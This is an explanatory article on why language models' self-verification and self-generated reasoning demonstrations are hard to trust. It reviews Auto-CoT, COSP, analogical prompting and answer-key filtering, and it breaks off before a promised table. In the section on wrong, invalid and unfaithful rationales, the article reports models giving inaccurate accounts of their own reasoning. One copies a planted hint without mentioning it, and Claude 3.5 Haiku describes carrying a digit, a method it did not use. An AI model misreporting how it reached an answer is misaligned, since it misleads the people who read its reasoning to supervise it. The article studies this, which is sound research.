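# Why language models' checks of their own work, and the reasoning examples they write for themselves, are hard to trust

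## What does it mean for a language model to check itself or write its own examples?

A language model is a computer program that estimates how probable different continuations of a text are. It can answer questions, write code and work through mathematical problems by adding one likely fragment of text after another. Developers train it on very large collections of text, and users steer it with a prompt, the text it receives before it starts to write. For a long time, people judged whether a model's answers were right and wrote the worked examples that show it how to handle a type of problem. Developers now leave much of this work to the models. Researchers call the model that produces an answer the solver and the model that judges it the verifier. When one model does both, they call it self-verification. A worked example is self-generated when the model that will use it also wrote its reasoning.

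That reasoning usually takes the form of a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed how much such steps could help. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt began with a solved problem about tennis balls. When the solved problem gave only its answer, the model answered 27. When it also spelled out the arithmetic, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is right.

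The tennis-ball problem was a demonstration, which is a worked example in a prompt, made up of a question, a rationale (the written steps) and an answer. Prompting with a few demonstrations is called "few-shot", and prompting with only an instruction is called "zero-shot". Neither changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. In the few-shot experiments of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the researchers typically gave GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, between 10 and 100 demonstrations.

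A single instruction can get a language model to write out its reasoning steps. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added "Let's think step by step" to the questions in MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several calculations each. An OpenAI model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. With eight handwritten examples that included rationales, the same model reached 93.0%, about 14 points higher. Developers now routinely train "reasoning systems" to write out their steps, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the recent gain in capability to such later-stage training and to extra computation at the time of use.

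### Why developers automate the writing

Good rationales are slow to write because they have to set out every step correctly, whereas a plain training example needs only a question and an answer. Wei and colleagues already regarded the effort of creating a large, high-quality set as a serious limit. Each kind of task also needs new rationales. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* that arithmetic and common-sense questions call for different demonstrations.

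How much rationales help can depend on who writes them. Wei and colleagues had several co-authors independently write rationales for the same questions. On a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others do not, accuracy was 99.6% with one co-author's rationales, 71.4% with another's, and 50.0%, no better than guessing, with none. In a preliminary trial on reversing a list of five items, two co-authors could not write a prompt that worked at all, while a third wrote one with which the model solved the task perfectly. On arithmetic, every writer's rationales beat prompting without them by a wide margin. Still, nobody could tell in advance which writer would do well, and the team suggested that a language model might generate the rationales instead. Zhang and colleagues built such a method, Auto-CoT, within the year.

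A further argument applies to training, as opposed to prompting. In their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) argue that once a model approaches or passes human ability in some domain, it may have little left to learn from human feedback. This applies only where models are already that good, while the argument from cost applies nearly everywhere.

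### Generating, selecting and using

A self-generated demonstration affects a model's output only while it is in the prompt, but training has lasting effects. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training an existing model on a chosen set of examples, which adjusts the weights so that similar text becomes more likely. A bad example can then affect answers to people who never saw it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, some procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from an external check, such as running a program against tests or comparing an answer with an answer key (a list of answers known to be correct). It may also come from the model itself, for instance when training rewards the answer the model gives most often across its own attempts.

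In most of these methods, the model generates one or more rationales for each question, a rule or judge selects among them, and the selected rationales are used in a prompt, a training set or a reward. Yang and colleagues divide the process into more stages, including separate ones for training and for improving answers at the time of use, but these three steps are enough to see where errors can occur.

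Errors can enter when the model generates the examples. Wei and colleagues report that a mid-sized Google model was asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire. It multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, but the wire is 48 inches long, so the answer is 8. Generation can also skew the whole collection toward easy questions, where the model needs examples least, because it often succeeds on those and seldom on hard ones.

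Whether selection catches the wire mistake depends on what information the selector has. An answer filter keeps a rationale only if its final answer matches the answer key, as in STaR, an early method for training a model on its own rationales. It would discard the rationale that ends in 24 but keep one that reached 8 through faulty reasoning. Where no answer key exists, developers rely on the model's own judgment, a vote among its samples, or rough signs such as length. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that models selecting their own data tend to prefer outputs that agree with errors they already make, which would concentrate those errors in the selected data. A selector can also discard sound work.

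The effect of an error that passes the check depends on how the example is used. If the example is in a prompt, the model may copy the error when answering a similar question. Fine-tuning on the example can make the model repeat the error regularly. Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards whatever scores well, including answers that score well only because the scoring is flawed. If the cycle repeats, the altered model also writes the next batch of examples.

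### Wrong, invalid and unfaithful

A rationale can lead to a wrong answer, contain invalid steps, or both. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 30 cm, so a model that gives 32 cm has the wrong answer. If the model instead calculates the third side as 16 cm, but then adds 13 to the other two sides and reports 30 cm, its answer is right but its rationale is invalid, because the answer does not follow from the steps as written.

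*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines a rationale as valid when each step is correct under the rules of its subject and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Wei and colleagues hand-checked 50 rationales that had led a 2022 model to correct answers on school mathematics problems, and found that two had reached the answer by coincidence. That is a small share, on fairly easy problems, but it shows that the answer and the reasoning need to be checked separately.

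An unfaithful rationale misreports how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a prompt that includes the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint, so that its answer is wrong as well as its rationale unfaithful. A rationale can also be unfaithful when the method it describes is valid. Researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. The model combined something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size with features that do addition. When the researchers asked how it had found the sum, it described carrying the one, a valid method that it had not used. Conversely, a rationale may reflect exactly what the model relied on and still be mistaken.

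*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that many researchers use "faithful" to mean logically consistent with the question and the earlier steps, which is close to what others call valid. In the narrower sense, a rationale is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. This matters a great deal to anyone who reads rationales to supervise a model, but much less for a worked example. A model can learn carrying from the Haiku explanation regardless of how Haiku reached its answer. Wrong answers and invalid rationales are the faults that spoil examples, and they are also the faults a verifier has to catch.

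### The case that checking is easier than solving

Self-verification is only worthwhile if checking an answer is easier than finding it, which is true of some problems. For example, finding a root of x³ + 2x = 33 takes a method or some trial and error, but checking a proposed root takes one line of arithmetic. A proposed root of 3 gives 27 + 6 = 33, so it is correct, while 4 gives 72 and fails. The check doesn't depend on how the solver found the number, so a mistake in the solving can't affect it.

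There are 168 prime numbers below 1,000, but this answer can't be checked by substituting it into an equation. A verifier without a reference table has to count the primes again, probably by the same method and with the same chances of making a mistake.

The argument that checking an answer can be easier than finding one comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work problems require. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, illustrate it with graph colouring, where each point in a network must be given one of a few colours so that no two linked points match. No known method finds such a colouring quickly for every large network, but a short program can check a finished one by comparing the colours at the two ends of each link. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies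 the argument to rationales: the solver has to find a chain of deductions from the question to the answer, while the verifier only has to confirm that each step holds.

Stechly and colleagues doubt that any of this applies to language models, because complexity theory describes procedures that a computer executes exactly. They argue that if a model's output is closer to approximate retrieval of text like its training data, the formal difficulty of a task should have little bearing on how well the model does it. This is a good objection to the inference from theory, but it does not show that models check badly. Nwadike and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a transformer, the design behind most current models, can in an idealised setting carry out any computation of a given length if it writes enough intermediate steps. A model could therefore go through the links of a network one by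 one, but experiments are needed to show whether it does so when asked for a verdict.

Confirming each step may not be enough either. In the wire example, 4 × 6 is 24, but the question doesn't call for multiplication. A verifier that checks only the arithmetic will approve the step anyway.

Factual questions have a different asymmetry between answering and checking. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compare "What is the capital of France?" with "Is Paris the capital of France?", which needs only a yes or no. They trained eight open models on invented facts, and the models consistently became able to confirm a fact before they could produce it. When the researchers changed the facts and retrained the models, the models gave the new answers to open questions but could still confirm the old answers alongside the new ones. This looks more like recognition than like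 substituting a root into an equation, because the model doesn't test the answer against anything outside its memory. Yang and colleagues review the wider evidence and conclude that checking doesn't always have an advantage over solving, and that the advantage varies with the difficulty of the problem and the abilities of both solver and verifier.

### When two judgments fail together

Even a fairly accurate verifier may be of no use, depending on which cases it gets wrong. Suppose two checkers each misjudge 20 of the same 100 cases. If their mistakes are independent, both will misjudge about 4 cases (20% of 20). They will disagree on about 32 others, and a person who checks every disagreement will miss only the 4 shared errors. If the checkers instead misjudge the same 20 cases, they will never disagree, and all 20 errors will go through. Errors are correlated when they coincide more often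 than they would by chance, given each checker's error rate.

The same arithmetic applies to a solver and its verifier. Suppose the solver gets 80 of 100 answers right and the verifier judges answers with 80% accuracy. If their errors are independent, the verifier approves 64 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones, so about 94% of the answers it approves are correct. If the verifier's 20 mistakes are all on the solver's 20 wrong answers, it approves everything, and only 80% of the approved answers are correct, the same as without a verifier. The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier approves, is 20% in the first case and 100% in the second. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures a verifier by its gain, which is the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of the solver alone. The gain is about 14 percentage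 points in the first case and zero in the second.

Two good models will often agree simply because both are right. To measure the overlap in their errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore considers only the questions that both models get wrong, and measures how often they choose the same wrong option. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, however, so a rate above a third does not by itself prove that the models share a flaw.

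All of this requires an answer key. Without one, a developer can ask a model the same question in several forms, including its negation, and look for contradictions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses such contradictions to set a minimum on how much error models share, but the method misses shared errors that are self-consistent, because they produce no contradictions. Self-verification is especially likely to miss these errors because the solver and the verifier have the same weights and training. A model that multiplied feet by inches while solving the wire problem may well read the question the same way when it checks the answer, and so accept 24 as correct.

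## How are reasoning demonstrations generated automatically, and how do their errors spread?

If a model misreads a question and its worked answer is then used as an example in a prompt, it can repeat the mistake on other questions. Researchers found this problem when they tried to replace handwritten demonstrations with generated ones, as in the Auto-CoT experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Those experiments mostly used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that newer models have superseded. Developers also have less use for such prompts now. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that recent reasoning models often do worse with worked examples than without them. But the 2022 experiments traced individual errors from a demonstration to a new answer, and later methods were largely responses to their findings.

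### How Auto-CoT builds a prompt

Auto-CoT starts from a set of questions without answers, such as the 600 in MultiArith, and builds a prompt of (usually) eight demonstrations.

1. A small language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each question into a vector, a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. An algorithm called k-means sorts the vectors into eight clusters. It assigns each vector to the nearest of eight centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats this until the clusters settle.
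3. In each cluster, the program takes the question nearest the centre.
4. GPT-3 answers that question after the words "Let's think step by step", which yields a rationale and an answer.
5. The program keeps the result if the question has at most 60 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and the rationale has at most five steps. Otherwise it tries the next-nearest question.

For most arithmetic datasets, the answer must also appear in the rationale. The prompt then contains one demonstration from each cluster, and the same eight demonstrations precede every test question. Choosing each cluster's central question seems to help. When Zhang and colleagues allowed only demonstrations with correct answers, central questions gave 93.7% accuracy on MultiArith, compared with 89.2% for questions picked at random within each cluster.

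No step checks the answers against an answer key. The length limits exist because wrong demonstrations often have long questions and long rationales. The limits therefore favour easy questions, and a wrong demonstration can still pass if it is short.

### Why similar questions made things worse

The clusters keep the demonstrations different from one another, whereas researchers commonly picked demonstrations that resembled the question being asked. Zhang and colleagues also tested that approach. For each MultiArith question, they took the eight most similar other questions and had GPT-3 write the rationales. Accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 78.7% without demonstrations and 86.2% with eight random questions.

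To find out why, they looked at the 128 questions that GPT-3 had got wrong without demonstrations. It still got 60 of them wrong (46.9%) with similar demonstrations and 33 (25.8%) with random ones. If these counts and the overall accuracies come from the same runs, similar demonstrations made GPT-3 miss about 43 of the 472 questions it had answered correctly on its own, and random ones made it miss about 50. In that case, similar demonstrations did worse overall only because they corrected fewer of GPT-3's original mistakes.

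An example in the paper shows how this happens. The question asks how long a chef who has cooked 8 of 15 potatoes will take to cook the rest, if each takes 9 minutes. Seven potatoes remain, so the answer is 63 minutes. The most similar questions were about the same chef with different numbers, and GPT-3 had misread them. In one, the chef has cooked 5 of 13 potatoes at 6 minutes each. In its rationale, GPT-3 correctly calculated 48 minutes for the remaining eight, but then added the 30 minutes already spent and answered 78. With demonstrations like this in the prompt, GPT-3 calculated 8 × 9 + 7 × 9 for the new question and answered 135, the time for all the potatoes.

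With random demonstrations, GPT-3 answered 63. These demonstrations also contained a mistake. In a question about a restaurant where adults pay $5 and children eat free, the rationale found the right bill of $35 for seven adults, then added the number of children and reached 43. But that mistake was unrelated to the meaning of "the rest", and GPT-3 did not repeat it. Zhang and colleagues call copying a mistake from a similar question "misleading by similarity".

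The errors were also unevenly spread. The team sorted the 600 questions into eight clusters and found that GPT-3 had answered 52.3% of one cluster wrongly, compared with 21.3% of the whole set. For a question in that cluster, a search for similar questions is likely to return several that the model also gets wrong.

If generated errors are the cause, similar demonstrations should do well when their rationales are correct. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two datasets with human-annotated rationales, and similar questions gave the highest accuracy on both. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy was 48.0% with similar questions, 47.6% with random ones and 46.9% with the usual handwritten prompt. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the figures were 39.7%, 36.2% and 35.8%. These results suggest only weakly that generated errors are the cause, because the gap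 between similar and random questions is about five questions on GSM8K and nine on AQuA, and similarity had failed on a different dataset.

### What one question per cluster guarantees

To argue for using clusters, Zhang and colleagues suppose that all the wrong answers lie in one of the eight clusters. They write that taking one question from each cluster then gives a better than 7/8 chance (87.5%) that all eight demonstrations are correct.

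This confuses two quantities. Under their assumption, seven demonstrations are certainly correct, so at least 7/8 of the *demonstrations* are right. The chance that all eight are right is one minus the remaining cluster's error rate, if the question from that cluster is picked at random. With an error rate of 52.3%, it would be 47.7%. On MultiArith, a cluster that holds all 128 errors must have an error rate of at least 128/600, or 21.3%, so under any clustering the chance that all eight are right is at most 78.7%, which is below 87.5%.

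The assumption doesn't hold either. Without the length limits and the other checks, three runs of Auto-CoT on MultiArith produced an average of 1.3 wrong demonstrations out of eight. That makes four in all, so at least one of the three prompts contained two or more, which must have come from different clusters. Clustering does limit how many demonstrations can share one misreading, as long as the questions that cause it fall into one cluster.

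The simple checks cut the average number of wrong demonstrations from 1.3 to 0.3 on MultiArith, and from 5 of 8 to 1.7 on AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems. They helped much less with common-sense questions. On one dataset, an average of 2.7 of 7 demonstrations were still wrong, and on another the average stayed at 2.3 of 6.

Some of the surviving mistakes are easy for a person to spot. In a GSM8K demonstration, a woman counts 100 customers on the first day and 150 on the second, and the three-day total is 500. The rationale gives 500 as the third day's count, but the right answer is 250. In an AQuA demonstration, a car that takes 20 hours at 60 km/h has to make the same trip in 10 hours. The rationale gives the required increase in speed as 300 km/h, but its final answer is the option 120. The correct increase is 60 km/h, which is not among the options. The rule measured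 only length, so it kept both of these short rationales.

### How much the errors cost

Despite these flaws, Auto-CoT's generated prompts matched or beat handwritten ones on each of ten datasets, usually by about a point. On MultiArith, accuracy was 78.7% with no demonstrations, 91.7% with handwritten ones and 92.0% with Auto-CoT. Auto-CoT may have done well partly because it built a new prompt for each dataset, while five of the six arithmetic datasets shared one handwritten prompt. The result also varied with the model. With Codex, an OpenAI model for code, Auto-CoT was 3.6 points behind the handwritten prompt on MultiArith and 7.3 points ahead on AddSub.

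Zhang and colleagues then varied the number of wrong demonstrations. Auto-CoT's accuracy on MultiArith did not fall significantly even when half of its demonstrations were wrong. Accuracy fell more for a comparison method that drew all its demonstrations from the same cluster as the test question. This fits the potato example, where the harm came from several demonstrations that shared a mistake.

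In another of their experiments, GPT-3's accuracy depended strongly on what the demonstrations contained. The handwritten prompt scored 91.7%. Shuffling the questions among the demonstrations lowered accuracy to 73.8%, shuffling the rationales lowered it to 43.8%, and shuffling the answers lowered it to 17.0%. Shuffling disturbs the whole prompt, so these results are only loosely comparable to those for a half-wrong prompt. Still, in a wrong demonstration like the potato one, the answer follows from the steps. Shuffling the questions leaves that link intact, which may be why it reduced accuracy the least. Shuffling the rationales or the answers breaks the link, and the model may then learn to write an answer unrelated to its reasoning.

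### Selecting by agreement

Tolerance for wrong demonstrations depended heavily on the model. In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Self-Adaptive Prompting*, Wan, Sun and colleagues (2023) ran Auto-CoT on two sizes of Google's PaLM and an older version of GPT-3. They also built a rival method, COSP, which selects demonstrations by how consistently the model answers.

COSP has the model answer each question seven times, with some randomness, and keeps only the rationales that end in the most common answer. It then measures how scattered the seven answers are with a normalised entropy:

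H = −(Σ p log p) / log 7

Here p is the share of the seven attempts that gave a particular answer, and the sum runs over the distinct answers. The score is 0 when all seven answers are identical, 1 when they all differ, and about 0.49 when they split four, two and one. COSP gives priority to questions with low scores. It also penalises repetitive rationales and demonstrations similar to those already chosen. The model then answers each question seven more times with the selected demonstrations in its prompt, and the final answer is the majority vote over all 14 attempts.

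The table gives accuracy in percent. Wan and colleagues took a majority vote over 14 attempts per question for every method, so the figures differ from single-attempt accuracy.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | MultiArith, PaLM (62 billion weights) | MultiArith, PaLM (540 billion weights) | AddSub, GPT-3 | GSM8K, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 95.2 | 43.5 | 10.2 |
| Auto-CoT | 9.4 | 99.0 | 31.9 | 6.6 |
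| COSP | 85.0 | 98.8 | 61.5 | 8.7 |
| Five handwritten | 81.0 | 96.0 | 63.3 | 16.7 |

On the larger PaLM, Auto-CoT did as well as any other method. On the smaller one, it severely hurt performance on the same dataset where Zhang and colleagues had found that prompts with half their demonstrations wrong did no harm. Wan and colleagues conclude that the effect of wrong demonstrations is "very model and task-specific". They suggest that a large model's mistakes tend to be single errors in otherwise sensible reasoning, whereas weaker models also produce gibberish, get stuck in loops and rely more on their examples. On AddSub, all five of Auto-CoT's demonstrations for GPT-3 were wrong, including one that added 7 and 9 to get 14, while all five of COSP's were right.

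The smaller PaLM also copied faults from demonstrations into its answers to questions that had little in common with them. One demonstration asked how many of the 28 carrots a girl and her mother picked were bad if 12 were good. Its rationale reached the right answer, 16, but then kept halving the number until it got to 0. Given this demonstration, the model correctly worked out that a boy had 19 dollars left, then halved that down to 0 as well. When a demonstration's rationale was correct but repeated its sentences, the model filled its answer with repetitions of "He had 11 dollars." Varying the questions doesn't prevent this, because the model copies the form of the text. Adding one clean demonstration to the carrot one restored the right answer.

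Agreement adds no information from outside the model. It works because there are usually many ways to get a problem wrong, so the correct answer tends to recur more often than any particular wrong one. Wan and colleagues found this pattern on nearly every dataset and model they tried. But if a model makes the same mistake every time, its answers agree as much as if they were correct. If GPT-3 read "the rest" as "the total" in all seven attempts, the potato problem would score 0, the best possible score, and COSP would favour it as a demonstration.

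COSP did worst where the model was weakest. GSM8K was so hard for the older GPT-3 that most of the demonstrations COSP chose were wrong, and accuracy was lower than with no demonstrations. Agreement among a model's answers is also weaker evidence that they are right when there are few possible answers. A model that guessed at random on yes-or-no questions would give the same answer at least six times out of seven on one question in eight. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the older GPT-3's agreement with itself was only weakly related to whether it was right.

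### Examples written for the question at hand

Analogical prompting needs neither a pool of questions nor a way to select from it. In *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) told a model to recall three to five related problems, solve them, and then solve the actual question, all in one response. One question was to find the chance that two pilots both get fish when the crew's three steak and three fish meals are handed out at random. GPT-3.5 first wrote and solved three problems about drawing coloured balls or marbles from a bag, then multiplied 3/6 by 2/5 and correctly answered 1/5.

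Having the model write its own examples deliberately brings back the similarity that Auto-CoT avoids, and nothing checks the examples. The method still helped on MATH, a set of competition problems, where GPT-3.5 scored 37.3% with its own examples, 34.9% with five from the dataset's own solutions, and 33.9% with only an instruction to think step by step. On GSM8K, Yasunaga and colleagues also compared the method with retrieving similar problems that came with human solutions. Self-written examples led to higher scores with the strongest of four older OpenAI models (61% to 57%), but lower scores with a much weaker one (9% to 11%).

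They then read 50 questions that the model had solved and 50 that it had failed. Relevant examples with wrong solutions preceded 9 of the successes and 12 of the failures, a small difference. In 28 of the failures, the examples were relevant and correct. Often the new question was harder than the examples, and in 8 cases the model had followed a correct example too closely.

Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant or Random*, tested whether the examples need to be relevant. They told GPT-3.5 to write either related problems or random ones before it answered. It scored 71.5% on GSM8K after writing related problems, 75.1% after random mathematics problems, and 75.3% after questions about biology. Related problems probably helped less because a problem related to a hard question tends to be hard too. In samples of 50 examples written for MATH questions, 62% of the related problems had correct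 solutions, against 86% of the random mathematics problems.

They then moved the examples into an ordinary prompt and replaced the answers with ones from GPT-4, a stronger model, which were mostly right. On MATH, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 44.4% with related examples, but only from 39.2% to 40.0% with random ones. Related examples were therefore worse than random ones when they contained the model's own errors, and better when GPT-4 supplied the answers. This tests misleading by similarity better than the Auto-CoT paper does, because only the solutions change, not the dataset or the example questions. On GSM8K, however, the two kinds of examples ended up almost level.

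Qin and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of the examples matters and their relevance doesn't, which seems too strong given their own result on MATH. In another test, they also replaced the answers in the related MATH examples with random numbers, and the model's accuracy fell only from 37.0% to 36.0%. If wrong answers make so little difference, the gain of more than seven points from GPT-4 probably came partly from something other than correct answers, perhaps better explanations.

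The benefit may also come from the process of writing examples rather than from the examples themselves. *Not the Example, but the Process* (Gwak, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared having a model write an example and solve the question in one response with giving it the same example in the prompt. On MATH, GPT-4o scored 37.9% when it wrote the example in its response, 32.6% when the example was in the prompt, and 33.3% with no example. Four other models also did best when they wrote the example as part of the response. If the process is what helps, checking the examples more carefully would improve this method little. But Yasunaga and colleagues had found the two arrangements about equally good. GPT-4o also scored only 50% on GSM8K without examples in the newer study, while the older GPT-3.5 had scored 75% in theirs, so the newer study's set-up may have held its models back.

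### Selecting with an answer key

None of these methods uses known answers. *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data* (Shum, Diao and Zhang, 2023) instead assumes that a developer has a few hundred questions with answers but no rationales. Its method, Automate-CoT, has the model write a rationale for each question, uses the answers to filter the rationales, and puts 100 that pass into a pool. It then uses the answers again to search the pool for the combination of four to eight demonstrations that works best.

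The search is a simple form of reinforcement learning that leaves the language model unchanged. Each place in the prompt has a set of probabilities, one for every demonstration in the pool. The program draws several prompts from these probabilities and measures how much probability the model, given each prompt, assigns to the correct answers to 100 training questions. Demonstrations become more likely in the next draw if their prompt did better than the batch average, and less likely if it did worse. The program uses a second set of 100 questions to choose which combination to keep.

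With text-davinci-002, this method scored 49.7% on GSM8K, compared with 47.9% for Auto-CoT and 46.9% for the handwritten prompt. Auto-CoT remained slightly ahead on a task that asks for the last letters of four words. The search mattered as well as the filter, since random choices from the filtered pool gave widely varying results. With a pool of only ten demonstrations, the method did no better than the handwritten prompt.

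Checking against an answer key catches a mistake even if the model makes it every time, which checking for agreement cannot do. It would have removed the potato demonstrations. However, Shum and colleagues assume that a correct answer almost always comes from correct reasoning, and rationales that reach the right answer by luck still pass the filter. The search offers some protection, since it becomes less likely to select a demonstration that misleads the model on the training questions. But it measures only whether a demonstration helps on those questions, so an invalid rationale that does no harm there will stay in the pool and may end up in the prompt.

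In *From Observation to Intervention* (October 2026), Ye, Liu and colleagues try to catch lucky rationales directly. They first apply an answer filter, then have a model turn each remaining rationale into a short program. They run the program with the numbers from similar questions with known answers, and keep the rationale only if the program solves enough of them. For the 4-foot wire that has to be cut into 6-inch pieces, a rationale that reached 8 by adding 2 to 6 would pass the answer filter, but the same sum gives 8 for a 5-foot wire too, where the right answer is 10. Ye and colleagues describe the surviving rationales as faithful, though the test shows only that a method also works on other questions. A model could write down a sound method that it never used, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with carrying.

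With Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, 86% of the mathematics rationales passed the answer filter, but only 52% also passed this test. Accuracy rose slightly on GSM8K, from 81.9% to 82.1%, and more on a task about working out dates, from 53.6% to 62.8%. But the same model scored 70.8% on the date task when it was only told to think step by step, so even the more carefully chosen demonstrations made it less accurate than having none.

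## Do errors in the demonstrations still matter for stronger models?

Filtering demonstrations is worthwhile only if their errors do harm, and the evidence on that seems to conflict. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) put wrong steps into three worked examples of an unusual kind of addition, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 46.4% to 6.0%. But in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B did better on geometry when every worked example in the prompt ended in a wrong answer than when the examples were the correct solutions that came with the dataset.

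The conflict is easier to resolve if we separate the things a demonstration can convey. It shows the answer format and a style of reasoning, such as how fully to spell out each step. It also links a kind of question to a kind of answer, and it can set out a procedure for getting from one to the other. A wrong step leaves the format and style intact, so it should do the most harm when the model has to learn the procedure from the prompt.

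### When the procedure is unfamiliar

Zhou and colleagues used a task of that kind, arithmetic in base 9. Digits in base 9 run from 0 to 8, so 6 + 7 is written 14. The team inserted extra steps into correct demonstrations without changing the questions or answers. Some steps were true but irrelevant, such as a remark that there are five oceans. Others used the wrong arithmetic, such as "5 + 9 = 14", which is invalid because base 9 has no digit 9. A filter that checks only final answers would have passed all of these demonstrations, because their answers were still right.

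GPT-3.5 scored 7.2% on base-9 addition with no demonstrations and 46.4% with three clean ones. When 6 of the 14 steps in each rationale were irrelevant, the highest number tested, it scored 26.6%. When 6 were inaccurate, it scored 6.0%, slightly worse than with no demonstrations. Gemini-Pro was much better at the task, scoring 88.0% after clean demonstrations, but it still lost 66.8 points when a third of the steps were inaccurate.

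Swapping the rationales among the three demonstrations did less damage, and GPT-3.5 scored 34.5%. A swapped rationale adds the wrong numbers, but it adds them correctly in base 9, so the model can still learn the method. Inaccurate steps also did less harm on questions about family relationships, where GPT-3.5 already scored 40.0% without examples. Accuracy fell from 45.7% with clean demonstrations to an average of 32.8%.

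### Format and style

Recent models have seen many step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems, so they have less to learn from a demonstration. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested several families of open models, including Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion weights, on GSM8K and MATH. They noticed that common test software marked some correct answers wrong because it took the last number in a response as the answer, although the prompt told the model to put its answer in a box. Demonstrations seemed to help because they taught the models to end their responses in the way the software expected. Once the team read the answer from the box, most of the stronger models did as well or better without demonstrations. Older or weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, still gained from them.

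The scoring method can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, gave Qwen2.5-7B one GSM8K demonstration and scored the same solutions in two ways. Accuracy was 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the dataset's own notation, and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to restate its final answer as a number. With 16 demonstrations, the two figures were 81.1% and 84.5%. The first method alone would suggest that adding demonstrations raised accuracy by 78 points, when it actually fell slightly.

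Pushkin and colleagues also compared demonstrations from the dataset with ones each model had written. They picked the demonstrations at random and averaged over ten runs. The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K, scored by the second method for the prompts with demonstrations. Mathstral is a small model that the company Mistral trained for mathematics.

| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
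|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| "Let's think step by step", no demonstrations | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Eight dataset demonstrations | 73.0 | 86.4 | 79.8 |
| Eight self-written demonstrations | 83.3 | 89.4 | 75.8 |
| Eight self-written with "Let's think step by step" | 85.5 | 91.5 | 82.0 |

Mathstral's score fell by almost 11 points with the dataset's demonstrations, but by only half a point with demonstrations it wrote itself. Both sets had correct answers, so correctness doesn't explain the difference. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that having to imitate someone else's style distracted the model. Llama, however, needed some guidance, because it sometimes stated an answer before reasoning when given only a question. Demonstrations of either kind helped, but the short instruction helped about as much.

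The team then cleaned the self-written demonstrations by cutting any text after the solution and using a simple automatic check to remove rationales that seemed incomplete. This changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points in either direction, except for the examples that Llama had written without the step-by-step instruction, where cleaning added between 0.7 and 2.2 points. The result suggests that stray text and incomplete rationales matter little to these models when the examples are mostly sound. But the researchers had already discarded every example with a wrong answer, so the result doesn't show how wrong answers affect accuracy, and a better check might have found flaws that theirs missed.

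Demonstrations may also help unusually little on grade-school mathematics, because models have been trained on so much of it. *TextReasoningBench* (2026), which covers a set of text classification tasks, reports that four demonstrations often helped Qwen3-8B, a recent small model, a good deal. They raised its score by about 12 points on one of the more subjective tasks and by about 10 on a sarcasm detection test, even when the model also reasoned step by step. Larger models gained less from the demonstrations.

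### Prompts full of wrong answers

Chung and colleagues put up to 128 demonstrations in a prompt, while Auto-CoT usually used eight. They tested reasoning on GSM8K, questions about detective novels, and the geometry and number theory parts of MATH. Going from 16 to 128 demonstrations raised the geometry accuracy of Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, from 66.2% to 73.1%. Models without a separate reasoning stage improved less reliably, and some, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, got worse.

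To compare sources of demonstrations, the team had each model randomly sample ten rationales for every training question. They built sets with only correct answers and sets with only wrong ones. The Qwen3 models made too few mistakes to fill a wrong set, so the team instead used their first rationale for each question, right or wrong, which means these unfiltered sets must have been mostly correct. All three kinds of set generally worked better as demonstrations than the dataset's own rationales.

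Chung and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with new questions and five random orderings of the demonstrations. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

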